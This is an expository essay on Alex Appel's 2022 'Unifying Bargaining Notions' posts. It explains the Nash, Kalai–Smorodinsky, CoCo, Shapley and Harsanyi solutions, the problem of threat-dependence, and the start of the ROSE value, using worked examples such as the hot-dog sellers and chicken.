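# Alex Appel's "Unifying Bargaining Notions": Nash bargaining, the CoCo value and the ROSE value

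## The question the posts ask, and the Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. For example, a buyer and a seller may both want a sale but prefer different prices. One way to study such cases is to model the haggling move by move. Another is the axiomatic approach, which is to find the outcome that meets certain formal criteria without modeling the haggling. The publisher's summary of *Bargaining Theory*, a short book on the philosophical uses of the subject, covers both approaches, along with work on how societies settle into bargaining conventions. John Nash founded the axiomatic approach in 1950.

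In 2022 Alex Appel asked what criteria of this kind would pick out in games of every sort, and not only in those that Nash had considered. Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published the answer in four posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for research on AI alignment. Daniel Filan (2021), introducing an interview with the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, credits Appel as co-author of Kosoy's posts on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act when one cannot put definite probabilities on events. The four bargaining posts are:

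- *Unifying Bargaining Notions (1/2)*, July 2022. Appel introduces the Nash bargaining solution and other ways of dividing gains, and finds an unexpected likeness between two of them, the CoCo value and the Shapley value.
- *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, July 2022. Appel shows that all of these are special cases of a general solution that John Harsanyi had found in 1963.
- *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, August 2022. Appel objects that the general solution pays players for inventing ways to hurt one another, and tries out a gentler one.
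- *Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost: Introducing the ROSE Value*, September 2022. Appel proposes a replacement that gives nothing extra to a player who merely acquires the power to harm.

The older bargaining notions apply to different kinds of game, and Appel shows that one rule yields each of them in the games where it applies. The blurb on *Unifying Bargaining*, the page that collects the posts, loosely describes this as a proof that the notions are "all equivalent".

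### Utilities, lotteries and disagreement

Appel's opening example is a couple choosing a restaurant. Neither will go without the other, and if they can't agree, they will eat cold canned soup at home, which both like least. This is a bargaining game, in which the players must agree on an outcome or else get the disagreement point, which here is the payoffs from the soup.

The payoffs are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the player always prefers the gamble with the higher average. If the soup scores 0 and a player's favourite restaurant scores 1, another restaurant scores 0.9 when the player is indifferent between eating there and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of the favourite and a 10% chance of soup. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so if U describes a player's preferences, 100U and 5U + 7 describe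 them equally well.

Players can also choose by lottery. If Alice and Bob flip a coin between sushi and Italian food, each one's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two. If each restaurant is a point on a graph, with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, the possible lotteries fill the smallest convex shape containing the points. In Appel's example, no other single restaurant beats Chinese food for both diners, but a coin flip between sushi and Italian does. Allowing lotteries therefore removes Chinese food from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved for one player without making another worse off.

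An obvious objection is that the numbers don't show how much each person cares. A gourmet and a person who barely notices food both score their favourite at 1. Appel offers some mild answers. The indifferent eater may be giving way on dinner in return for concessions elsewhere, or may care about the partner's enjoyment, in which case the eater's own utility function should give some weight to the partner's ratings. One reader found the example misleading because real couples bargain with an eye to the future. Appel conceded that the bargain over a whole relationship can look quite unlike the sum of separate bargains. For example, Alice may get her way on the interior decorating, which matters more to her, and Bob on the food.

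A harsher answer is that a perfectly selfish person who does not mind their partner's sulking will bargain just as hard whether they like sushi a lot or only a little.

### "Chaa" and three requirements

Appel therefore sets human fairness aside. On this view, the true bargaining problem is something like dividing a pile of resources with nonsentient aliens who are willing to fight for it. Comparing how much each side would enjoy the resources is no use, since the aliens enjoy nothing. The relevant comparison is between the deals on offer and what each side could get without a deal. Appel coins the nonsense word "chaa" for the outcome such reasoning would lead to. It means a mathematically distinguished point, in a game where both sides want to avoid a destructive conflict, that is neutral enough for aliens to have probably thought of it too.

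Appel requires three things of any such point. First, it must lie on the Pareto frontier. If a rule chose a point that left both players short of the frontier, they could treat it as a new disagreement point and bargain again so that both did better, and the two steps together would make a better rule. Second, rescaling or shifting either player's utilities must not change the chosen outcome, because it does not change the player's preferences. Third, the choice must be symmetric, so if swapping the players leaves the available payoffs and the disagreement point unchanged, both players must get the same payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, symmetry and Pareto optimality together lead to mutual cooperation. In chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, Appel's answer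 is to flip a coin for who goes straight.

If aliens rejected the Nash solution, they would most likely disagree about symmetry. The essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* grants that symmetric demands are less risky, since a wider range of agents will accept them, and that evolution tends to favour agents who prefer them. "But mindspace is large", and some minds may commit themselves to demanding more. One of Appel's readers raised a related worry that parties who dislike each other's rules would have to bargain over the rules first. Little seems settled about that earlier game, except that the outcome should be on the frontier and leave nobody below their fallback. "Chaa" therefore seems best understood as a name for a good candidate convention, since Appel gives no proof that every intelligent species would converge on it.

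### Two solutions that meet them

Write u₁ and u₂ for the players' payoffs under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for their payoffs at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

among agreements that leave neither player worse off than disagreement. On the plot, this product is the area of a rectangle with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner on the frontier. It is easy to check that the units do not matter. Multiply player 1's utilities by 100 and every rectangle becomes 100 times larger, so the largest one stays the largest; a shift moves u₁ and d₁ together and cancels out.

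Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. Let m₁ and m₂ be the most that players 1 and 2 could each get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The rule selects the point where the line from (d₁, d₂) to (m₁, m₂) crosses the frontier, so each player receives the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both meet Appel's three requirements. In the restaurant game they agree on a two-thirds chance of Italian food and a one-third chance of sushi, but they usually differ, and singling out either one requires a further axiom. Nash's axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the solution stay the same if players remove options it did not use and keep the disagreement point. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom, monotonicity, requires that player 2 not end up with less if player 1's best case stays fixed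 and player 2 can get more at each level of payoff for player 1.

The Nash solution can break monotonicity. For the shape with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (3/4, 3/4) and (0, 1), and disagreement at (0, 0), the Nash solution is (3/4, 3/4). Adding the corner (1, 0.7) enlarges the shape, so that for every positive payoff player 1 can get, the most player 2 can get is higher than before. Yet the Nash solution moves to the new corner, and player 2's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both players' payoffs rise slightly, to about 0.77.

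Appel is wary of counting this against Nash, though it looks like a point against it. Utility has no fixed unit and the best outcome is set at 1, so raising the middle of the frontier amounts to describing a different player 2, who minds less about missing the best outcome, rather than giving player 2 extra utility.

### Do unused options matter?

Appel objects more sharply to Nash's own axiom. Suppose the available payoffs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1), again with disagreement at (0, 0). The other two corners can be read as deals. Deal X, at (1, 0), is player 1's favourite and is worth nothing to player 2. Deal Y, at (1/2, 1), is player 2's favourite, and player 1 values it half as much as X.

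The frontier is the edge between X and Y, along which u₂ = 2 − 2u₁. The product u₁(2 − 2u₁) is greatest at u₁ = 1/2, so the Nash solution is deal Y, at (1/2, 1). Each player's best case is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky line is u₁ = u₂, which meets the frontier at (2/3, 2/3). The players reach that point with a lottery that gives Y a two-thirds chance and X a one-third chance.

Next, delete outcomes that favour player 1.

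| Outcomes available | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| The whole triangle | (1/2, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| None worth more than 2/3 to player 1 | (1/2, 1) | (4/7, 6/7) |
| None worth more than 1/2 to player 1 | (1/2, 1) | (1/2, 1) |

The Nash column is the same in every row, so player 1 could lose every outcome better than Y and be no worse off. Appel finds this baffling, because in ordinary haggling a negotiator uses such outcomes as bargaining chips, offering to drop an outrageous demand if the other side drops one too. These chips don't raise player 1's payoff under the Nash solution, but under Kalai–Smorodinsky they raise it from 1/2 to 2/3. The middle row is the clearest test of the axiom. The players have lost only outcomes better for player 1 than the agreed payoff, and (2/3, 2/3) is still available, yet player 1's payoff under Kalai–Smorodinsky falls to 4/7.

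A reader of the first post defended the axiom, writing that it may be counterintuitive inside a given game but makes bargaining more robust to variation in how the game is defined. The triangle illustrates this too. Suppose the world really contains only deal Y and the soup, and player 1 invents a deal X that gives player 2 nothing. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, player 1 gains 1/6 by adding X and player 2 loses 1/3, while under Nash player 1 gains nothing. The same reader suggested a compromise: drop the axiom, but let some unbiased earlier round of bargaining settle what the game contains. Another reader pointed out that the right axioms depend on the purpose. Someone designing a standard for sharing radio spectrum wants whatever works best, and does not care if an option that nobody would have used disappears.

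The disagreement seems to depend on who decides which options are on the list. Appel is right that ignoring real leverage is odd when circumstances fix the options, but if the bargainers write the list themselves, a rule that rewards padding gives them a reason to add options just to get a better deal. The parties also can't easily settle the matter by each arguing for the better principle, since in the triangle player 1 does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 under Nash.

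The Nash solution can also be justified without the disputed axiom. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) proves that it is the only solution that does not depend on the scale of utilities and satisfies a different condition, modelled on the CoCo value. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) compares the two rules as ways for agents to compromise and concludes that Nash's may serve as a good Schelling point, an answer that people choose without consulting one another because it stands out. Appel declares no winner in the first post, since several points look plausible.

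### Games that come without a disagreement point

Both rules require d₁ and d₂, which most games do not specify. In a bargaining game, each player has a veto, and everyone knows what happens if someone uses it. But two shops setting prices will each charge something whether or not they talk, so the outcome if talks fail depends on the prices they then choose. Nash addressed this problem in 1953.

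One response is to stipulate a fallback for when the players fail to agree. In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, Soileau (2008) supposes that one of the two players, each equally likely to be picked, then chooses the bargain, within a reasonable restriction. This gives an answer when the rules of the game specify this fallback. Otherwise, we have to derive the fallback from the players' possible actions.

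An obvious candidate is each player's maximin value, the most that player can guarantee whatever the others do. Another is a Nash equilibrium (a separate idea from the Nash bargaining solution), in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but a game may have several.

The maximin value is least controversial in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a dollar from the other if the faces match and loses a dollar if they do not. A player who always shows heads can lose every time, but a player who flips the coin guarantees an average of 0. The opponent can guarantee the same, so neither has reason to hope for more. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee is also the lowest the other can hold them to.

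The remaining tool is money. A game has transferable utility if the players measure their payoffs in money, value it linearly and can pay one another. People value money only approximately linearly, since a tenth million rarely matters as much as the first. In a game with transferable utility, we can no longer rescale one player's utilities alone, because that would be like counting one player's winnings in cents and the other's in dollars.

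Say that Pedro, a street vendor, will sell a burrito for no less than $2, and Pierre, a tourist, will pay up to $14. The surplus, what the two gain in total by cooperating, is $12. The Nash solution maximises (p − 2)(14 − p), which puts the price p at $8 and gives each of them $6 of the surplus. The same pattern holds in any two-player bargaining game with transferable utility: the players choose whatever makes the total payoff T largest, then pay each other until both have gained equally over disagreement. Player 1 ends up with

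(T + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

Under this formula, a player gains fifty cents by raising their own fallback by a dollar or by lowering the other player's fallback by a dollar.

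## The CoCo value, the Shapley value and Harsanyi's general solution

Under that formula, only the difference d₁ − d₂ affects how the players divide the total. So when each player chooses what to do if talks fail, player 1 wants to make d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants to make it as small as possible. This contest is zero-sum, so it has a definite value, which can replace the missing disagreement point. Nash proposed this scheme in 1953 under the name "bargaining with variable threats".

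The economist Ehud Kalai and the computer scientist Adam Kalai reached the same answer by taking the payoffs apart. If an outcome pays A dollars to player 1 and B dollars to player 2, then

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2,
B = (A + B)/2 + (B − A)/2.

The first terms are identical, so they describe a game in which the players want the same thing. The second terms add up to zero, so they describe a game of pure conflict. Each player's CoCo value (short for cooperative-competitive value) is the highest payoff in the shared game plus that player's maximin value in the zero-sum game. The players carry out the plan that is best in the shared game and use the zero-sum game only to calculate who pays whom, and how much.

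### Two hot-dog sellers

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the example of two hot-dog sellers in a beach town. There are 80 customers at the airport and 200 at the beach. Player 1 makes $3 per customer and player 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| Player 1 goes to | Player 2 goes to | Payoffs | Shared game (each) | Contest (player 1, player 2) |
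|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100, −100 |

Without an agreement, both go to the beach, since each earns more there whatever the other does. They make $400 between them, although $680 is available. The best entry in the shared game is 340 each. In the contest, player 1 again does better at the beach wherever player 2 goes, and player 2 limits the damage to 100 by going there too. The CoCo value is therefore

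(340, 340) + (100, −100) = (440, 240).

To reach it, player 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays $160 to player 2, who earns $80 at the airport. Each ends up $140 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

If the sellers could sign contracts but not pay each other, the Nash solution, with both at the beach as the disagreement point, would be to flip a coin for the beach. Player 1 would average $420 and player 2 would average $140, so both would do worse than they do with the payment.

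Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that for two players with transferable utility, all the major solutions that let players choose their threats give the same answer, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten. This is because, with money, each solution splits the gain over a fixed threat equally, as in the burrito sale.

### Five axioms

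The Kalais also derive the value from axioms. When both players know the whole payoff table, five are enough:

- Pareto optimality: the two values add up to the largest available total.
- Shift invariance: adding $100 to a player's payoff in every cell of the table raises that player's value by $100 and leaves the other's unchanged.
- Payoff dominance: a player who earns more than the other in every cell gets at least as much as the other.
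- Redundant strategies: adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Monotonicity in strategies: an extra strategy never lowers its owner's value.

Nash equilibrium violates the last of these, since a player can lose by having an extra option.

A draft by Kalai and Kalai (2010), *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, gives a proof that trims the game. The proof takes any rule that obeys the axioms and shifts the payoffs until the CoCo value is (0, 0). Player 1 then has a strategy, perhaps a mixed one, that earns on average at least as much as player 2 gets, whatever player 2 does. The proof adds this strategy to the table as a separate row, which changes nothing, and deletes player 1's other rows, which cannot raise player 1's value. By payoff dominance, player 1 gets at least as much as player 2 in the remaining game. The total is zero, so player 1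 gets at least zero. The same argument works for player 2, and since the two values sum to zero, both are zero. Deleting rows might shrink the total, so before deleting any, the Kalais give the players the option of raising both payoffs equally, by mutual consent, up to the best total, and show that this option leaves the value unchanged.

With private information, they need a sixth axiom, that knowing more never lowers a player's value. In another version of the hot-dog story, one seller nets 20 cents a hot dog to the other's $2, but has a perfect weather forecast. Using the forecast well helps bring their expected total to $182, and the CoCo value gives the forecaster $55 of it, compared with an average of $10.30 without an agreement.

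### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total that a group has produced. It requires a number v(S) for every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players, which is what S could produce by itself. Imagine the players joining one at a time in random order, each claiming whatever their arrival adds. A player's Shapley value is the average of that claim over all orders. For player i in a group N of n players, it is

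φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S without i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The factorials give the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley showed that only this formula hands out the whole total, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, treats interchangeable players alike and adds up across separate projects.

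*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives the example of an official who can license only one of several projects. Suppose there are two applicants, each with a project that would earn $6 million. The official adds nothing by arriving first and $6 million by arriving second or third, for an average of $4 million. An applicant adds $6 million only by arriving second, just after the official. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each applicant's value is $1 million. The official's share measures how large a bribe the position could attract.

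Appel noticed that a small rearrangement of the Shapley formula makes it look like the CoCo value. Take a coalition S without player i, and pair it with the coalition of everyone else except i. If one has |S| members, the other has n − |S| − 1, so both have the same factorial weight. We can therefore swap the two subtracted terms without changing the sum. If we now let S stand for the coalitions that do include i, the formula becomes

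φᵢ = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S) − v(N∖S) ],

where N∖S is everyone outside S. A player's Shapley value is thus an average of the margins by which the player's own side outproduces the other side.

The CoCo value for n players has the same weights. The only change is that δ(S) replaces v(S) − v(N∖S). To find δ(S), let S and N∖S fight as two teams in a zero-sum game, in which S maximises its own total payoff minus the other team's. With three players, the underlying split of player 1's payoff A is

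A = (A + B + C)/3 + (A − B − C)/3 + (A + C − B)/6 + (A + B − C)/6,

which is one fully shared game and three games of one player against the other two.

Kohlberg and Neyman give an equivalent formula that is easier to compute. It averages δ(S) over the coalitions of each size that contain the player, then averages the results over all sizes. The official alone can refuse both applicants, so the margin is 0. With one applicant or both, the margin is 6, so the official's value is again (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = $4 million.

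The two values agree here, but they can differ when one coalition's actions affect what another can get. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's games, player 2 chooses between the payoffs (1, 5) and (2, 4), but player 1 can shut everything down and leave both with 0. The usual way to apply the Shapley value sets v(S) to the most that S can guarantee. Player 1 can guarantee 1, player 2 can guarantee nothing, and together they can make 6, so the Shapley value is (3.5, 2.5). This calculation combines two incompatible plans for player 1, who must stay open to secure the 1 and shut down to hold player 2 to 0. The CoCo value comes from a single contest and is (3, 3). If shutting down costs player 1 a dollar when player 2 has chosen the first option, the CoCo value moves to (2.5, 3.5). The Shapley value stays the same, although the threat has become more expensive. The two values are certain to agree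 when each coalition's total depends only on what its own members do, which is the sense in which the Shapley value is a special case.

### More than two players

The Kalais' five axioms are harder to extend beyond two players. Shiran Rachmilevitch shows in *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019) that, with three or more players, adding a mild axiom about dummy players makes the five axioms inconsistent.

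Payoff dominance seems to be the axiom to give up. *Cooperative Strategic Games*, a working paper by Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), gives an example with four players. Player 1 can either let everyone have 1 or block the project, which costs player 1 some amount and leaves the other three with 0. If blocking costs 1, player 1 earns no more than any other player in any cell of the payoff table. Yet player 1's value is 1.25 and everyone else's is about 0.92, because player 1 can side with some of the others against the rest. The n-player value still satisfies the Kalais' other four axioms.

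Kohlberg and Neyman derive this value from a different list of requirements. They keep Shapley's, restated for games with strategies, and add "balanced threats", which requires that everyone get zero if δ(S) is zero for every coalition, including the whole group. Their dummy requirement covers only a player who affects nobody and always receives zero. They reject the broader requirement that removing a player with no choices should not change anyone else's value, since such a player may still pay the others to act in its interest.

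*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) extends the value to games that move through a series of states. One can either measure each coalition's threat power over the whole future or apply the one-shot value separately in each state. The two methods always give the same result for two players, but Chen and colleagues give a three-player game in which they differ.

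### An imaginary currency

Most games have no money in them. Appel gets around this by looking at the slope of the Pareto frontier. Suppose that, near some point on it, one more small unit of utility for Alice costs Bob three. The point then maximises

3 × (Alice's utility) + 1 × (Bob's utility).

The 3 and the 1 are importance weights. When each player's utility is multiplied by their weight, the given frontier point maximizes the sum. The weights are also prices in an imaginary currency that buys small moves along the frontier, where Alice pays three coins for a unit of her utility and Bob pays one for a unit of his. Only the ratio of the weights matters, and at a corner of the frontier several ratios work.

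To test whether a frontier point is a CoCo equilibrium, we multiply each player's utilities by that player's weight at the point, compute the CoCo value as if the currency were real, and divide by the weights to get back to utilities. The point is a CoCo equilibrium if the result is the point itself. Reaching it then requires no transfers of the imaginary currency.

For example, let the available payoffs be all nonnegative pairs with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1, and let either player's veto leave both with 0. At the point (0.8, 0.6), the weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The best total is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 coin, so each player gets half a coin. Converting back gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for player 1 and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 for player 2. This pair is outside the circle, so the players cannot reach it and the original point fails the test. Player 2 had the lower payoff at that point and therefore the lower weight,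 so each coin converts to more utility for player 2 than for player 1. The test succeeds only where the payoffs are equal, at about (0.71, 0.71).

That is also the Nash solution, and the agreement is no accident. In a bargaining game, each player can force the disagreement point by refusing, so the contest is worth a₁d₁ − a₂d₂ coins. The CoCo value then splits the gains over disagreement equally in coins. If the result is the point (x₁, x₂) itself,

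a₁(x₁ − d₁) = a₂(x₂ − d₂).

Along the frontier, when player 1 gains a small amount ε, player 2 loses (a₁/a₂)ε. The Nash product (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) therefore stops rising exactly when x₂ − d₂ = (a₁/a₂)(x₁ − d₁), which is the same equation.

The choice of units doesn't affect the solution either, because if Alice multiplies her utilities by 100, her weight falls by a factor of 100. Shapley had used the same device in 1969 to extend his value to games without money. *Value Equivalence Theorems* (Hart, 1994) describes the weights as the rates at which the players' payoffs trade off at the solution.

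### Harsanyi's route

Appel was looking for a version of the CoCo value that did not need money, and was surprised to arrive at the Nash solution. Harsanyi (1963) had already found the same general solution in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. He had started with the Nash solution and looked for a way to do without a given disagreement point.

With two players, Harsanyi's idea is that both know they will end up at the Nash solution, so each chooses a fallback that will tilt it in their own favour. With more players, every coalition has a threat against everyone outside it, and its members also bargain among themselves. Let uᵢ(S) be what player i would get if S fought the rest. Harsanyi treats this as a sum of dividends, one from each coalition within S that includes i. For player 1 in a group of three, the dividend from the full group is

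u₁(123) − u₁(12) − u₁(13) + u₁(1).

Appel could not see why this expression should measure what the full group adds, and asked readers for help. It measures this because u₁(12) and u₁(13) each include what player 1 gets alone. Subtracting both removes that amount twice, so the last term adds it back once.

In Harsanyi's equilibrium, one set of importance weights applies to every coalition. Each coalition picks the threat that maximises its weighted total minus everyone else's, and its members receive equal dividends, measured in coins. Appel's n-player CoCo equilibrium has the same conditions on weights and threats, but the payoffs within each coalition follow the Shapley-like formula. Appel proves that the two definitions give the same equilibria.

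The proof is several pages of alternating sums, but the theorem depends on the Shapley value splitting each group's dividend equally among its members. In the licensing example, each pairing of the official with one applicant has a dividend of 6, and the full group has a dividend of 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, since the second applicant adds nothing. The official therefore gets 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, and each applicant gets 3 − 2 = 1, as before.

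Harsanyi proved that an equilibrium exists if payoffs are bounded, the set of possible payoffs is not flat, and the frontier has no corners. Games with unlimited payments do not meet the first condition, but their CoCo value still exists. Harsanyi suggested handling corners by rounding them off slightly and taking a limit, but did not carry out the proof. *λ-transfer and Harsanyi NTU values* (1991) contains a more general existence theorem.

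It is less clear whether the equilibrium payoffs are unique. Harsanyi wrote that they are for two players, for bargaining games and for games with transferable utility, but not always otherwise. Appel could find no example of a game with more than one set of equilibrium payoffs, even in the paper that Harsanyi cited for one, and suspected that nobody had checked. *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart, 1985) gives axioms that only Harsanyi's rule satisfies, but the rule may still allow several outcomes in one game.

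### In what sense the notions are one

The Nash solution, the Shapley value and the CoCo value are all special cases of Harsanyi's solution, but they aren't equivalent and don't take the same inputs. The Nash solution needs a disagreement point but not money, the Shapley value needs a total for each coalition, and the CoCo value needs a table of strategies with payoffs in dollars. They agree where their domains overlap, as in the burrito sale.

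In *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining*, Rachmilevitch derives the Nash solution using a key axiom that comes from splitting bargaining solutions into cooperative and competitive parts. This gives independent support for the link between the Nash solution and the CoCo value.

Harsanyi's solution is not the only one with these special cases. According to *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining*, Harsanyi, Shapley, Guillermo Owen and others built their general solutions to match Nash's for two players. McLean (2002), in *Values of non-transferable utility games*, surveys several that reduce to the Shapley value when utility is transferable. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, in *Bargaining and value* (1996), model the bargaining process and get both the Shapley value and the Nash solution as special cases. In general, though, their model leads to the consistent value of Michael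 Maschler and Owen, which differs from Harsanyi's solution. They also prove that, within a certain class of variations on their procedure, any that yields the Shapley value when utility is transferable must yield the consistent value when it is not.

This last result is probably the best reason to doubt that Harsanyi's solution is the natural meeting point. It is not decisive, because Hart and Mas-Colell start from what each coalition can achieve, while Harsanyi also has to work out what the coalitions would threaten. Harsanyi's solution also has some advantages. Alvin Roth and Wayne Shafer had published examples in which Shapley's 1969 value seemed to go wrong. In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart found that Harsanyi's solution, which had received much less attention, behaves differently in those examples.

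Appel came to dislike the general solution for another reason, which is that every coalition's threat counts harm to outsiders as a gain.

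## Why threats pay under the CoCo value, and the ROSE value for two players

The hot-dog game shows how much this harm is worth. Its CoCo value is (440, 240). Now give player 1 a button that destroys $200 of player 2's earnings and costs nothing to press. Pressing it can only lower totals, so the best entry in the shared game is still 340 each. In the contest, though, pressing it adds 100 to player 1's score in every cell. With both sellers at the beach, player 1 now scores 200 instead of 100, and the CoCo value becomes

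(340, 340) + (200, −200) = (540, 140).

Player 1 never presses the button. The sellers work in the same places and serve the same customers as before, but player 1 pays player 2 only $60 instead of $160. Each extra dollar of damage the button can do raises player 1's payoff by fifty cents. With a $600 button, the CoCo value would be (740, −60), so player 2 would hand over everything earned at the airport plus another $60. Anyone who expects others to bargain by this rule therefore has a reason to develop more damaging threats.

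### The axiom behind it

Appel traces the problem to the Kalais' monotonicity axiom, under which an extra strategy never lowers its owner's value. The Kalais use it to prove that player 1 gets at least as much with all their strategies available as with only the one that does best in the contest. Appel rejects this step because you might pay a lot to someone who would otherwise have to hurt you, but refuse to pay someone who could choose to do something else.

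The game of chicken shows why an extra option can hurt. Two drivers get $6 each if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, the one who swerves gets $2 and the other gets $7. If the first driver's car has no steering wheel, it can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves and the first driver gets $7. If the car has a steering wheel, the opponent can insist that both swerve, and the first driver gets $6.

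The CoCo value satisfies the axiom here only because it gives the driver without a wheel $4.50. In the contest, the opponent's best move is to crash, which eliminates that driver's $5 lead, so the two drivers split the highest available total, $9, equally.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom from the standpoint of an arbiter, who would naturally reward players for revealing options, or at least not punish them, because this helps to maximise the total. That argument is good for the steering wheel, which raises the drivers' best total from $9 to $12, but it does not apply to the hot-dog button, which cannot raise any total.

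### A first repair

Appel first tried to change the fallback. Under the CoCo value, a player may choose a fallback just because it is bad for the other side, and would regret the choice if talks failed. In the third post, Appel proposes using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, recommends a move to each player, and neither can gain by ignoring it. The players would then split the gain over this fallback equally.

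A game can have many correlated equilibria, so the players still have to bargain over which one to use as the fallback. In one equilibrium of chicken, driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves, for payoffs of (7, 2). The best total is 12, so splitting the remaining 3 equally gives (8.5, 3.5). If the drivers swap roles, the result is (3.5, 8.5). One reader suggested bargaining over the fallback in rounds, until the remaining range was too narrow to be worth arguing about, but did not know whether the range would always shrink. With more than two players, it is also unclear whether a coalition's opponents should act as a single player or separately.

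The repair does not fully solve the problem of the button either. Without the button, the only correlated equilibrium in the hot-dog game has both sellers at the beach, and the equal split again gives (440, 240). With the button, player 1 loses nothing by pressing it, so fallbacks in which player 1 always, never or sometimes presses it are all correlated equilibria. The result can be anything from (440, 240) to (540, 140). If pressing the button cost player 1 even a cent, the result could only be (440, 240).

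### Is paying for threats a fault?

Some readers doubted that anything needed repair. One argued that the threats seem ugly because of empathy and morality. On this view, empathy is part of a person's utility function, and including it already makes hurting others less attractive. Morality reflects some kind of bargain that people already live under, and contemplating all-out threats feels like tearing it up. The reader granted that nobody reasonable wants to do that, but didn't think this made the solution wrong as an ideal. Kohlberg and Neyman also count the ability to make threats as part of what a player's position is worth, which makes sense if the aim is to appraise the position.

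This is a better answer to the charge of ugliness than to Appel's point about incentives. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model the incentives directly. Two sides claim the same land. Each first divides its labour between producing goods and making guns, which would help it win a fight. They then divide the land by a rule they both know in advance. The model compares the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with two others:

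- Split the surplus: both sides gain equally over what they would expect from a fight.
- Equal sacrifice: both sides fall equally short of their best case.

When the two sides are alike, both do best under equal sacrifice, where the threat of a fight matters least. Both do worst under split the surplus, the closest of the three rules to the CoCo value, because guns shrink the surplus for both sides but strengthen only their owner's claim. This ranking can fail when the sides are very different or the land matters little. Guns in this model take resources to make, whereas Appel's buttons take none to press. But inventing a new way to hurt people presumably takes resources too.

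Another reader defended extreme fallbacks using decision theory. Appel had objected that a player would regret carrying out such a fallback once talks had failed. That regret matters to an agent who decides afresh at each moment, but an updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when a different act looks better later. Such an agent might well adopt the policy of going straight if bargaining breaks down, because having that policy gets it a better deal. The reader also suggested basing the fallback on what really happens when talks fail, but admitted that this is hard to measure if the players always agree.

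But an updateless agent could equally adopt a policy of ignoring threats. A comment under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that the threatener and the target face much the same choice. The target wants to be known for refusing whatever the threatener does, so that threats are pointless, and the threatener wants to be known for threatening whatever the target does, so that refusal is pointless. Updatelessness alone doesn't seem to settle which of them succeeds.

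Appel finds the same difficulty in chicken. A driver can go straight and dismiss every protest as a threat, reasoning that the other driver's best reply is to swerve. Two drivers who reason like this will crash, since each assumes they move first. Specifying who moves first makes it much clearer what each driver should do, and Appel's replacement for the CoCo value starts from there.

### Threat resistance

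Appel's fourth post turns the complaint about threats into an exact requirement. Suppose the players in any game also have buttons that destroy other players' utility, up to a limit for each button, at no loss to themselves. They can press these buttons alongside any ordinary move. A solution is threat-resistant if adding the buttons leaves the payoffs unchanged, whatever the limits are. The limits can differ, so one player may have a powerful button and another none. If the limits had to be equal, one could object that the threats cancel out.

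Appel also wants the solution to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in anyone's preferences has only a tiny effect on the payoffs. Under both requirements, a player who slightly enjoys hurting you can get only slightly more from you than one who doesn't care.

### When one player can only pay

Appel starts with games in which only one player has moves. Suppose player 1 has a permanent stall at the beach, so player 1 can only offer money. Player 2 can go to the airport, for payoffs of (600, 80), or to the beach, for (300, 100). The CoCo value is still (440, 240). Appel's answer is (580, 100). Player 2 can make $100 without any help, so player 1 offers $20 to make the airport just as good, plus a cent to break the tie.

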